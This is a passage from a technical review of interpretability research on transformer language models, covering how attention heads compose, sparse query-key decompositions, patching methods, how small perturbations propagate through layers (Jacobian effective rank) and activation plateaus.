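One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the heads that bring "Sally" forward to the end of the prompt, some pairs of query and key features favour any name, and others favour names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads make the second kind of match possible by attending from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and adding the information that the preceding word was "Aunt". The attention scores in these earlier heads come mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key. This previous-token step therefore seems to match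 content as well as position, although the analysis ignored positional information.

Kamath and colleagues then reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to the keys of the relevant heads. The values and the rest of the network still received the original state, so the edit could affect the prediction only through the attention weights. When they removed the features completely, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

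They had to edit 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start to do so in its place. When they froze the attention of all the unedited heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits. Perturbing one head may therefore change the attention of several others even when the output stays the same.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the query side. When asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes". One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the colour matches the fruit, and another group does so if it doesn't. The researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of both groups. Attention to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the model's answer changed to "No".

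Feature pairs explain attention scores, but not how tokens compete in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues could inspect the competing tokens by hand but had no automatic way to find the important ones.

The method also works on looser forms of induction. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found induction heads throughout the layers of the same model. Early-layer heads often match identical tokens, while middle-layer heads can match translations, antonyms or rhymes. In a poem, one head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query carries a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line, and the key carries a feature for a line break after that sound. The head then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would.

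Luger and colleagues also traced a case of key composition that isn't apparent from the text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, a head attends from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from this "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambia features into the state at "a". The later head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08. But the median weight for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so a mismatch alone doesn't explain the original 0.87. The swap also changed the query and left the Zambia features in place, so it is weaker evidence for key composition than the edit to the keys at "Sally".

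### A few directions carry most of a score

Features come from an autoencoder that researchers have to train. A head's own weights offer another way to divide up its scores. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, multiplied the query and key matrices of each head in GPT-2 small into one matrix and applied a singular value decomposition. This gives 64 pairs of directions, and the score is proportional to

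$$\sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

Each of the 64 terms in the head's attention score is the product of $\sigma_k$, the reading token's component along $u_k$, and the other token's component along $v_k$. Franco and Crovella looked at cases where a head gave more than half of its attention to one token. They set aside the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less and counted the rest. Usually no more than 20 terms remained, and often only two or three.

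The number of direction pairs a head uses depends on its task. Head 4.11, a previous-token head, mainly uses one pair. Head 8.6, which helps the model avoid the repeated name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, uses about six. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, uses many because it has to compare whole token identities. The same sparsity appeared on ordinary text.

Franco and Crovella took the part of an early head's output that lay in a later head's important directions, and either subtracted it from the residual stream or added it a second time. Subtracting it almost always made GPT-2 worse at choosing the right name, and adding it made the model better. The edited state usually had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original, and its length changed by less than 1 percent, which implies that the edit was less than about 5 percent of the original state's size.

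This is some of the clearest evidence that a small change can matter if it lies in a direction that a later head reads. The evidence is limited because the researchers compared each edit with an edit along randomly chosen other directions of the same head, but didn't give the two edits the same length. They also measured the effect on the model's choice of name, and some of that effect may have bypassed the later head's attention. However, they also tested changing only the later head's input, and in some cases this had a larger effect than changing the residual stream for every later layer.

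A follow-up, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), measured the attention weight itself. It treated each combination of an earlier component and one direction as a possible signal. The method removes the most influential signals one at a time, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the attention weight drops below a threshold. A signal that raises all the scores equally no longer counts as important, because it leaves the weights unchanged. The resulting maps were much smaller than those of an earlier method that worked with scores. On the task with two names, the average number of connections fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, a larger Google model. Most signals used a single direction.

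Removing some of these signals often affected which name the model chose, even though the edited state kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original. If the two states have equal length, that similarity corresponds to a change about 14 percent as large as the original state.

The signals also depended on the prompt. GPT-2 used different signals when the order of the two names changed, while Pythia-160M was more sensitive to small changes in wording. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the same heads often took part but received different signals. A perturbation that redirects a head in one prompt may therefore not act along the direction that matters in another.

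Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) used a different decomposition in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* and also found that high attention scores arise when query and key features align in a small number of dimensions.

### Frozen and recomputed attention

Researchers can keep an edit but freeze the later attention weights at their levels from the unedited run. The remaining effect comes from changes in value vectors and feed-forward outputs. Subtracting it from the edit's full effect gives the part that requires the attention weights to change.

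This subtraction also counts the interaction between weights and values. In the earlier example, where a head's output fell from 9 to 5.6, the subtraction gives a drop of 1.6 from the values and 1.8 from the weights. Inserting the changed weights into an otherwise clean run gives a drop of 3. Both 1.8 and 3 are correct, but they measure slightly different effects, so researchers have to state which experiment they ran.

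Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns in their two-layer model to isolate value composition, in which information passes through the values of two heads in a row. Removing every such path hardly changed the model's loss, so information relayed this way did little for its predictions. The early heads still mattered because they had helped to create the frozen patterns.

Freezing attention patterns can also hide how earlier layers affect them. Anthropic's attribution graphs of March 2025 trace how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers and to the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) froze the attention patterns and the normalization scaling so that these contributions would add up exactly. Their graphs show what information heads move between tokens, but not why the heads attend to those tokens. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the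 graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally" and leaves out the role of "Aunt" in directing attention there. Kamath and colleagues developed their feature pairs to explain why heads attend where they do.

In a less obvious case, a prompt asks for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" has almost no influence on the answer in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns. An early instruction that worked only by redirecting later heads would be just as hard to see in the graph.

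In tests, a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks predicted the effects of edits reasonably well a few layers after an edit, but much less accurately many layers after it. Frozen attention may be one reason for the decline, but the replacement also makes reconstruction errors.

### When gradients miss a changed attention weight

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and large models have billions of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. For a component whose value changes from $n$ to $n'$, the estimated effect on the output measure $L$ is

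$$(n' - n)\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}.$$

This formula is first-order, like the one for softmax, so it can fail badly when a head is saturated and the replacement query or key would shift its attention to another token. Induction heads are often saturated. Elhage and colleagues had already warned that gradient methods could overlook the token before the attended one, which is the token the mark records.

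Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, showed that the problem occurs in practice. In Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Replacing them often changed an attention weight greatly.

The corrected method, AtP*, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after softmax. This correction takes less compute than two additional forward runs for all queries and keys together, and it removed most of the errors in that test. AtP* also addresses cases where a direct and an indirect effect nearly cancel, so that a small error in either makes the estimate far too low.

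If a later head was saturated, an older gradient-based map that shows no influence from an early token on that head's attention is weak evidence that there was none. Franco and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging gradients over a range of inputs to rank the signals, then using the real softmax to check the effect of removing each one.

### Learned directions can create attention changes

Gradient estimates can understate an effect on attention, while distributed alignment search, a popular patching method, can overstate one. For each pair of inputs with different answers, this method runs the model on the first input but replaces a hidden state's component along a learned direction with the same component from the second input. Training adjusts the direction until the model gives the second input's answer.

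*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared replacing only the part of a state along a learned direction with whole-state patching, which copies the entire state from the second run. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, read pairs of movie reviews with opposite sentiments. At the verb in layer 10, whole-state patching changed the model's answer 9 percent as much as replacing the whole review did, while replacing only the part along the learned direction changed it 86 percent as much. Across six small models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region where the two inputs could differ.

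Patching part of a state can affect a head's score more than patching the whole state if the rest of the change has the opposite effect. Suppose that a state has two numbers, that a head's score rises by 1 for each unit of the first number, and that the states in the two runs differ by (0, 10). Patching the whole state leaves the score unchanged because the first number is the same in both runs. Patching only the part along the direction (1, 1) changes the state by (5, 5), so the score rises by 5, enough to increase an attention weight from 0.01 to 0.60. This patch gives the first number a value that neither input would produce by itself. In whole-state patching, the other part of the change, (−5, 5), cancels the rise.

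More generally, let $a$ be the gradient of the score and $\Delta$ the difference between the two states. To first order, whole-state patching changes the score by $a\cdot\Delta$, while the best single direction changes it by

$$\tfrac12\left(a\cdot\Delta + \|a\|\,\|\Delta\|\right).$$

This can be large even when $a\cdot\Delta$ is zero. The best direction lies halfway between the direction the head reads and the direction in which the states differ.

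The experiments partly support this account. Freezing later attention removed 58 percent of the learned directions' total excess over whole-state patching, and nearly all of the excess at the verb in the movie reviews. However, the proof covers only the first layer that reads the edited state. In that layer, no head's attention to the verb rose by more than 0.02. The clear increase came one layer later, and only when the replacement came from the negative review. In the opposite case, the same direction lowered attention to the verb and hardly affected the answer.

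Such directions can also be found without training. The average difference between the states for the two answers had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction to match the effect of whole-state patching instead of changing the answer as much as possible, most of the excess disappeared.

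If an edit to an early state along a learned direction raises a later attention weight, the later head is sensitive to that direction. This does not show that the model uses the direction in the same way on ordinary text, or that an instruction would produce the same change. Whole-state patching at the same place tests this, because it adds only differences that the model produced.

In these experiments, whole-state patching kept 90 percent of its total effect on the answer when later attention was frozen, so the differences between the inputs affected the answers mostly without changing attention weights. Some of this probably comes from patches at the last word, where the change can affect the answer without first passing through another token. The tasks also used mostly short sentences, and few required the model to find and repeat an earlier pattern. In tasks that do, the answer depends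 on which token the induction heads attend to.

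## Small random changes followed through every layer

Franco and Crovella's edits to GPT-2 small were tiny, but they lay along directions that a known later head reads. Random changes aren't aimed at any head, so measuring how much of one remains many layers later gives a baseline for judging directed edits. Two studies followed such changes through every layer of trained models. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured how large the difference becomes at each layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated which directions pass through the layers most strongly.

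### A nudge to one token's embedding

Jaca and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model with 28 layers and hidden states of 1,536 numbers. They added random vectors to the embeddings, which changed the input to the first layer but not the text. The length of these vectors, called the perturbation radius, was mostly between 0.00025 and 0.0005. A vector of length 0.0004 added to a single token's embedding changes each of its 1,536 entries by about 0.00001. A much smaller perturbation would have been lost to rounding in 16-bit arithmetic, and a much larger one could have changed the first word of the answer. The paper doesn't give the length of the embeddings, so the relative size of the perturbation is unknown.

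Jaca and colleagues made slightly shifted copies of one token's embedding and measured how far the token's hidden state moved at each layer. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. Phi-4-mini-instruct, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the middle layers mix in as much context as possible and the last layers then select the next token, but they didn't test this explanation.

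They also varied the radius $r$. On the plateau, the size of the difference was proportional to $r^{0.993}$, with an uncertainty of 0.007 in the exponent, so doubling $r$ multiplied the difference by 1.99. A linear system would have an exponent of 1, so a first-order approximation describes the effect of these nudges well even after many layers. The proportionality failed only at the smallest radii, where rounding kept the difference from shrinking further.

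A difference that stays the same length across layers can still lose influence, because normalization shrinks it more as the state grows. Jaca and colleagues measured the difference's absolute length and don't report how the length of the states changes with depth, so the difference could be shrinking steadily relative to the states even though its absolute length plateaus.

Vardhan and Teja's experiment on Pythia-410M shows how much the growth of the states can affect the difference between two runs. They rotated every token's state by a displacement of 5 in layers 8 to 15, and the difference from the clean run was 35.9 at layer 15 and 123.8 at the last layer. Two vectors that are 124 apart can't both be shorter than 62, and the states in the middle layers had lengths of only 15 to 25, so at least one of the runs must have ended with much longer states. Rescaling the states by the same displacement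 gave differences of 12.7 and 38.9. After layer 15, where the interventions stopped, both differences grew by similar factors (3.4 and 3.1). Neither difference shows the late decline found in the other study, but these perturbations were far larger.

The late decline does appear in an older type of Transformer. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced single tokens in 500 movie reviews with their nearest neighbours in embedding space. In a 12-layer BERT model, the average difference rose with depth and then fell in the last layer. They attribute the fall to fine-tuning, which had adapted that layer to classify reviews as positive or negative. This explanation can't apply to a model that generates text, so the similar declines may have different causes.

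### What the attention layers contribute

Jaca and colleagues separate re-routing (changed weights) from mixing (changed values), as the account of a single head above does. They estimated the greatest factor by which each attention layer can amplify a small change to the whole sequence. This factor, the spectral norm of the layer's Jacobian, was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. The feed-forward blocks could also amplify changes at every layer, and in all but the first few layers, they amplified even randomly oriented changes on average.

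The attention factor can exceed 1 even if the attention weights don't change. The value and output matrices together had a norm above 1 at every layer, so mixing alone could amplify some changes. Mixing can also make a change grow with the square root of the sequence length. If 100 tokens all attend only to the same token and copy a change of norm 1 from it, the combined change has norm $\sqrt{100} = 10$, even though the attention weights are the same as before.

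The attention entropy is better evidence that the weights were free to change. Jaca and colleagues divided the entropy by its maximum and found ratios between 0.4 and 0.8 across heads and layers. In a context of 1,000 tokens, a ratio of at least 0.4 means that no single weight can exceed about 0.69. Emadi's sensitivity factor $\theta$ is then at least 0.85, close to its maximum of 1, so a suitable change in the scores could shift a large share of the attention.

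That conclusion holds for a head only if its own ratio is in this range. If the reported values are averages, some heads could be saturated, as induction heads often are. Jaca and colleagues used entropy to describe the model's ordinary attention and didn't compare the attention weights of nudged and unnudged runs, so their measurements show that many heads could have responded but don't show whether any did.

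### The latent phase

The same study followed nudges through generated text, where each new token becomes part of the input for the next. The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a nudge can change every probability without changing the text. If "the" has a probability of 0.41 and "a" has 0.38, a nudge that shifts them to 0.40 and 0.39 still produces "the".

In about 90 percent of the pairs of runs, the two answers began with identical tokens. During this latent phase, the runs differed only in their hidden states, and the difference sometimes shrank. Eventually they produced different tokens, and the distance between the runs jumped. From then on, their inputs differed by whole tokens instead of by a tiny change in the embeddings.

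These jumps complicate the comparison with chaos. In a chaotic system, nearby paths separate exponentially on average, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. Exponential curves generally fitted the measured distances poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also recorded how many tokens passed before the answers first differed. Their results support the claim that tiny changes can eventually alter a long answer, but are weaker evidence for a steady rate of divergence. The full analysis of generated text also covers only one model. The near-linear response across layers is a separate result about what happens before any token changes.

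Another experiment limited how far back each token could attend, using a nudge of 0.0001.

| Attention span | What happened to the answers |
|---|---|
| The token itself only | Never diverged, since no information passed between tokens |
| A few tokens | Diverged almost at once |
| Intermediate | Never diverged, since the nudged prompt left the span before any token had changed |
| Long enough to keep the prompt in view | Diverged consistently, but later |

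The researchers conclude that attention carries the perturbation forward. This has to be true in a Transformer, but it could happen through changed values alone, without any change in the attention weights. In the latent phase, the later hidden states differ but the generated text doesn't. Whether the later attention weights differ has not been measured.

### Multiplying the layers' Jacobians

Measuring the length of a difference doesn't reveal which directions survive. For that, Fernando and Guitchounts computed the Jacobian $J_\ell$ of every layer, the matrix that turns a small change in the layer's input into the change in its output. In a 32-layer model, numbering the layers from 0, the chain rule gives

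$$\delta_{\text{out}} \approx P\,\delta_{\text{in}}, \qquad P = J_{31} J_{30} \cdots J_1 J_0.$$

The product $P$ has a set of perpendicular input directions, each with its own stretching factor, or singular value $\sigma_i$. The effective rank summarizes how evenly the stretching is distributed:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

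The effective rank is 4,096 if all 4,096 directions in a model are stretched equally, and close to 1 if one direction is stretched far more than the rest.

Fernando and Guitchounts used 1,000 text samples and three models. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B both have 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers, and Gemma 4 E4B has 42 layers and states of 2,560. The effective rank of the map from the first layer's input to the last layer's output was 6.7 in Llama, 5.9 in Gemma and about 42 in OLMo. In Llama, about 7 of 4,096 directions therefore account for nearly all of the effect that a change in the first layer's input has on the final state. Changes that enter at later layers have more directions available, and the number of directions narrows most steeply in the early layers.

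Training creates most of this bottleneck. An untrained copy of OLMo, with random weights, had an effective rank of about 326. This figure may be too low, because the calculation for the long products in Llama and OLMo kept only the 512 strongest directions, which capped the effective rank at 512.

The worst-case bounds discussed earlier assume that each layer amplifies exactly the direction that the layer below has just amplified. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next. In Llama the average overlap was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what two random sets of directions would give. In trained OLMo it was 0.032, twice the random value but still small. Multiplying the layers' maximum amplification factors therefore greatly overstates the expected growth in these Jacobians.

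An important limitation is that the researchers calculated each Jacobian by passing the hidden state of a text's last token through an isolated copy of the layer, as if that token were the only one in the text. The state reflects the earlier tokens, but the layer can't attend to them. An effective rank of 7 therefore describes the sensitivity of a chain of single-token layers, which may differ from the model's sensitivity when it processes a whole text.

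Averaging may also make the bottleneck look narrower than it is. Fernando and Guitchounts averaged each layer's Jacobian over the 1,000 samples and appear to have multiplied these averages together. If a change moves the output by +3 in one text and −3 in another, the average response is zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that, because of this cancellation, the singular values of an average Jacobian can differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians. But averaging probably doesn't fully explain the bottleneck. Fernando and Guitchounts cite an analysis in which Golden linearized Llama 3.2 3B at individual inputs and found a similar collapse, to between 1 and 3 on a related measure.

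### What removing non-normality does

The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it scales vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. In a normal matrix, such as a symmetric one, they determine how much every direction is stretched. In a non-normal matrix they don't, as this example shows:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of $M$ are 0.5, but a change can still grow before it shrinks. $M$ turns (0, 1) into (4, 0.5), which is about four times as long, and the lengths after the first five steps are roughly 4.0, 4.0, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.3. A change along (1, 0) halves at each step. The effective rank of $M$ is almost exactly 1, and replacing its entry of 4 with 0 raises it to 2.

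Fernando and Guitchounts separated each layer's Jacobian into a part that holds its eigenvalues and a non-normal part, then scaled the non-normal part and multiplied the Jacobians together again. They changed only the matrices in their calculation, not a running model.

| Model | Non-normal part removed | As trained | Non-normal part doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
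| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The table gives the effective rank of the whole product. The values for the trained models differ somewhat from the main results, especially for OLMo. Removing the non-normal part raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models. Scaling the non-normal part made almost no difference in untrained OLMo.

As a control, replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of the same overall size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the bottleneck depends on how training arranged these entries and not only on their size. Non-normality doesn't explain the whole bottleneck, though, because Llama without the non-normal part still had an effective rank of only 45 out of a possible 512 in this calculation.

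The non-normal part also made the product several orders of magnitude larger. The learned structure therefore narrows the range of surviving directions and amplifies those that remain.

### How a change can grow while most directions fade

Growth and effective rank measure different properties. For a randomly oriented change in $d$ dimensions, the average squared growth is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \sigma_i^2.$$

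Effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values, so multiplying them all by 100 would make every resulting change 100 times larger but leave the effective rank the same.

Suppose a network with four directions multiplies changes in one of them by 10 and halves changes in the other three. A random change grows about fivefold (root mean square), yet the effective rank is 1.05. Almost any random change comes out pointing mostly along the amplified direction, because its components in the other three are now small by comparison. The growth Jaca and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with the bottleneck, although the two studies used different models and only Jaca and colleagues ran complete texts.

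The other 4,089 directions weaken relative to the strongest seven, but the network does not necessarily erase them. One of them could keep its original strength through all 32 layers and still contribute little to the effective rank if the strongest seven grew a hundredfold.

The bottleneck also helps explain why a random control can leave the last layer almost unchanged when a directed edit of equal length does not. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 4 percent of its length in any given set of seven directions. An edit of the same length confined to the seven strongest directions would therefore be about 24 times as large along them.

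Later layers can strongly transmit a change along a direction in which hidden states normally vary little. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction picked out by an average Jacobian can explain arbitrarily much or arbitrarily little of the variation in a model's states. Researchers who look for influential directions only where the states vary most could therefore miss some that transmit changes best.

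### From hidden states to attention weights

Neither study measured how an early perturbation changes later attention weights. In Fernando and Guitchounts's calculation, the weights could not change, because a softmax over a single score always gives 1. Their Jacobians therefore include no re-routing and no effect of one token on another. They also give the token's own value full weight, although in real text a token's attention weight on itself may be only a few percent.

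Jaca and colleagues measured their profile in the complete model, so re-routing could have contributed to it. But the profile follows one token's hidden state, and changes in values or feed-forward outputs could have produced the same curve. Their attention Jacobians cover the whole sequence, but each describes the output of a single layer rather than its attention weights.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured how changes to one token's hidden state at a given layer affect another token's state at the last layer, by computing a Jacobian for each pair of positions. Changes to earlier layers had larger effects overall, and a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Many of the strong pairs linked a token to itself or to a close neighbour. Others involved a few positions that affected many later tokens, or a few that were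 affected by many earlier ones. An early change can therefore spread to many tokens or to almost none, depending on the token where it starts.

Some directions also have a lasting and consistent effect on later tokens. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues averaged the Jacobians from a middle layer to the final states of later tokens. The directions that this average transmitted most strongly had larger effects than random directions, and their effects varied less between later tokens and between texts. An instruction would need this kind of effect to influence a whole prompt in the same way. But both sets of Jacobians combine re-routing, mixing and feed-forward effects, so they don't measure how much of the influence passed through changed attention weights.

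Ordinary attention weights partly predict which tokens have the most influence on a model's output. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) ranked the tokens in 85 documents in two ways, using Qwen2.5-0.5B. One ranking used how much attention each token received, weighted by the size of what each head passed on, and the other used how strongly a small change to the token's embedding affected the output. The average rank correlation was 0.64. Their explanation for this correlation treats the attention weights as fixed, so it covers how attention combines information from different tokens, not how the weights change. Token influence in Mamba and RWKV-4, two kinds of language model without attention, matched the attention pattern of Transformers about as well. The correlation therefore partly reflects which tokens matter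 in the text, and it can't show that changing a token's embedding would redirect attention.

To predict a changed attention weight, one would have to stop the product of Jacobians at the head in question. For a change $\delta$ made after layer 1 and a head in layer $\ell$, the first-order response is

$$\Delta a \approx J_{\text{softmax}}\; S_\ell\; J_{\ell-1} \cdots J_2\; \delta.$$

Here each Jacobian must cover all token positions, and $S_\ell$ is the matrix that turns changes in the hidden states into changes in the head's scores. The layers above the head don't appear in the formula, but the effective ranks that Fernando and Guitchounts report are all for products that run to the last layer. Those ranks therefore don't measure how many directions can still affect a head in a middle layer.

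A change can fade before the last layer and still alter attention weights in earlier layers. Suppose a change halves every four layers, and at full strength would add 2 to one token's score in any head that reads it. Eight layers after the edit, it would add 0.5. In a head that had split its attention equally between that token and one other, this would raise the token's weight from 50 to 62 percent. After 28 layers, less than 1 percent of the change would remain, and it would raise the weight in a similar head only from 50 to 50.4 percent.

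The redirected head may also pass on different information, and this new change then travels through the remaining layers. A complete Jacobian would include this second change, but a single-token Jacobian leaves it out. An early edit could therefore seem to disappear in the single-token calculation but still affect the final state through a changed attention weight.

Conversely, a change that survives to the last layer may leave a given head's attention weights almost unchanged.

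*How Perturbations Propagate* measured changes in attention directly, but for a much larger perturbation. It replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones and compared the attention entropy of GPT-2 small's 144 heads before and after. Heads that behaved more like induction heads tended to show a larger rise in entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.57. For previous-token heads the correlation was −0.47. An average over all heads would hide this difference. These results are correlations, and replacing tokens changes what the heads can attend to, while a small change to an embedding does not.

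## Changes that vanish and changes that jump

Jaca and colleagues found that the response was nearly proportional to changes of about 0.0004. For much larger and much smaller changes, other researchers have found flat stretches, where the output hardly responds, next to sudden jumps. The patterns at the two scales look alike on a graph but have different causes. Training makes a model's output insensitive to some changes more than half as long as the hidden state, while rounding hides changes with lengths around a ten-billionth.

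### Flat stretches around real hidden states

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text and changed the last token's hidden state just before block 1, the second of the 12 layers. They compared the next-token probabilities and the last token's state in a late layer with those from a run without the change. For the probabilities, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.

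One version of the experiment rotated the state in a random direction and kept its length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Rotating a state by an angle $\theta$ displaces it by $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times its length, so a 40-degree rotation displaces it by 68 percent of its length, far more than the changes of around 5 percent described as small in earlier examples.

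Heimersheim and Mendel found no flat stretch when they applied the same rotations to random vectors drawn from a normal distribution. The flat stretch therefore seems to surround the states that the model computes from text, and they call it an activation plateau. The comparison matters because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so even a perfectly linear response would look flat at first on such a graph. But the comparison may show only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on vectors that no text would produce, as they acknowledge.

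### Sharper boundaries with size and training

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found plateaus in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the last token's state after the first layer from two prompts, $A$ and $B$, and moved from one state to the other in 50 steps. At each step they inserted the intermediate state into the run on prompt $A$ and measured how far the last token's final state had moved:

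$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A + \alpha(B-A)) - F(A) \rVert.$$

Here $F$ stands for all the remaining layers, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. If the response were linear, this distance would grow in a straight line, whereas the KL divergence would still have a flat stretch.

For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the final state hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the two states lie in separate stable regions with a sharp boundary between them. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line, which they interpret as both states lying in the same region. They divided each curve by its final value, so a curve can be straight even when the total change is small.

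In a repeat of the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were steeper in larger models. The curves were nearly straight in untrained models and sharpened during training, so models learn the plateaus. This sharpening continued for longer in OLMo-7B than in OLMo-1B. The plateaus don't follow directly from individual units switching in the feed-forward blocks, since hundreds or thousands of these units changed sign in the last layer while the output crossed a single boundary.

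Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, Google's open models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, later did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, as well as in five other models.

### The error-correction hypothesis

Heimersheim and Mendel were testing the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. These errors could build up if layers passed them on. Toy models suggest that a network has to remove small disturbances while preserving real features.

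Suppose a layer removes any change of less than 1 along a feature's direction. A change of length 3 along one feature passes through. A change of the same length spread evenly over 100 perpendicular features puts only 0.3 on each, so the layer removes all of it. The hypothesis therefore predicts plateaus, and that a change concentrated on a few features will leave the plateau at a shorter length than a diffuse one.

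To test the second prediction, Heimersheim and Mendel moved a state either towards another real state or towards a random vector with similar statistics. The output changed sooner when the state moved towards the real one. A reader objected under the post that neither result requires superposition. Many similar texts should get similar predictions, the reader argued, so any accurate model should tolerate small differences between states. If the model also reads information along particular directions, changes in those directions should have larger effects. Heimersheim replied that some kind of error correction is still needed to explain the results, though not necessarily the kind that superposition requires.

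The evidence for sensitive directions weakened within months. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that moving from a state $x$ towards a target $t$ means adding a multiple of $t - x$, which also subtracts part of $x$. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, where two real states are an average of 82 apart, a move of 41 towards a typical target removes half of the original state. The effect could therefore come from removing part of $x$ rather than from adding part of $t$.

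Their improved baseline uses the difference between two other states, $t_1 - t_2$, so the original state is no longer part of the direction. On about 2 million tokens, these directions changed the output less than the old ones did, and the gap between real and random states nearly disappeared. Both old directions had subtracted the original state, so it remains unclear why real targets had looked more effective. In a note added to the 2024 post, Heimersheim expressed less confidence in that result.

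The new baseline also removed an apparently serious anomaly in the reconstructions made by sparse autoencoders. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing a state with its reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than a random change of the same length did. Gurnee's random changes were equally likely to point in any direction, while real states vary much more in some directions than in others. Compared with random changes whose statistics resembled those of real states, the reconstruction errors in layer 6 had about the average effect for their length, though results in other layers varied considerably.

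### Pure directions and mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim returned to the question in 2026 with a stricter test. They built candidate feature directions from at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In each model, they rotated the last token's state in layer 2 and found the angle at which the state in the second-to-last layer had moved by a set amount. They used only the part of each direction perpendicular to the original state, so that no direction could have a larger effect just by subtracting more of that state.

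They compared pure directions with mixtures of two. If the response reaches the threshold at angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ along the pure directions, and at $\alpha$ along a mixture with proportions set by $\varphi$, they fit the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

A linear response would give an ellipse, with $p = 2$. A larger $p$ means mixtures have to go further than pure directions before the plateau ends. The median $p$ was 2.30 for the concept directions and about 2.2 for directions from a sparse autoencoder. It was 2.02 both for random directions and for average differences between randomly paired states, which have realistic statistics but no shared concept.

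The advantage is real but small. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives

$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_1} = 2^{\frac12 - \frac1p}.$$

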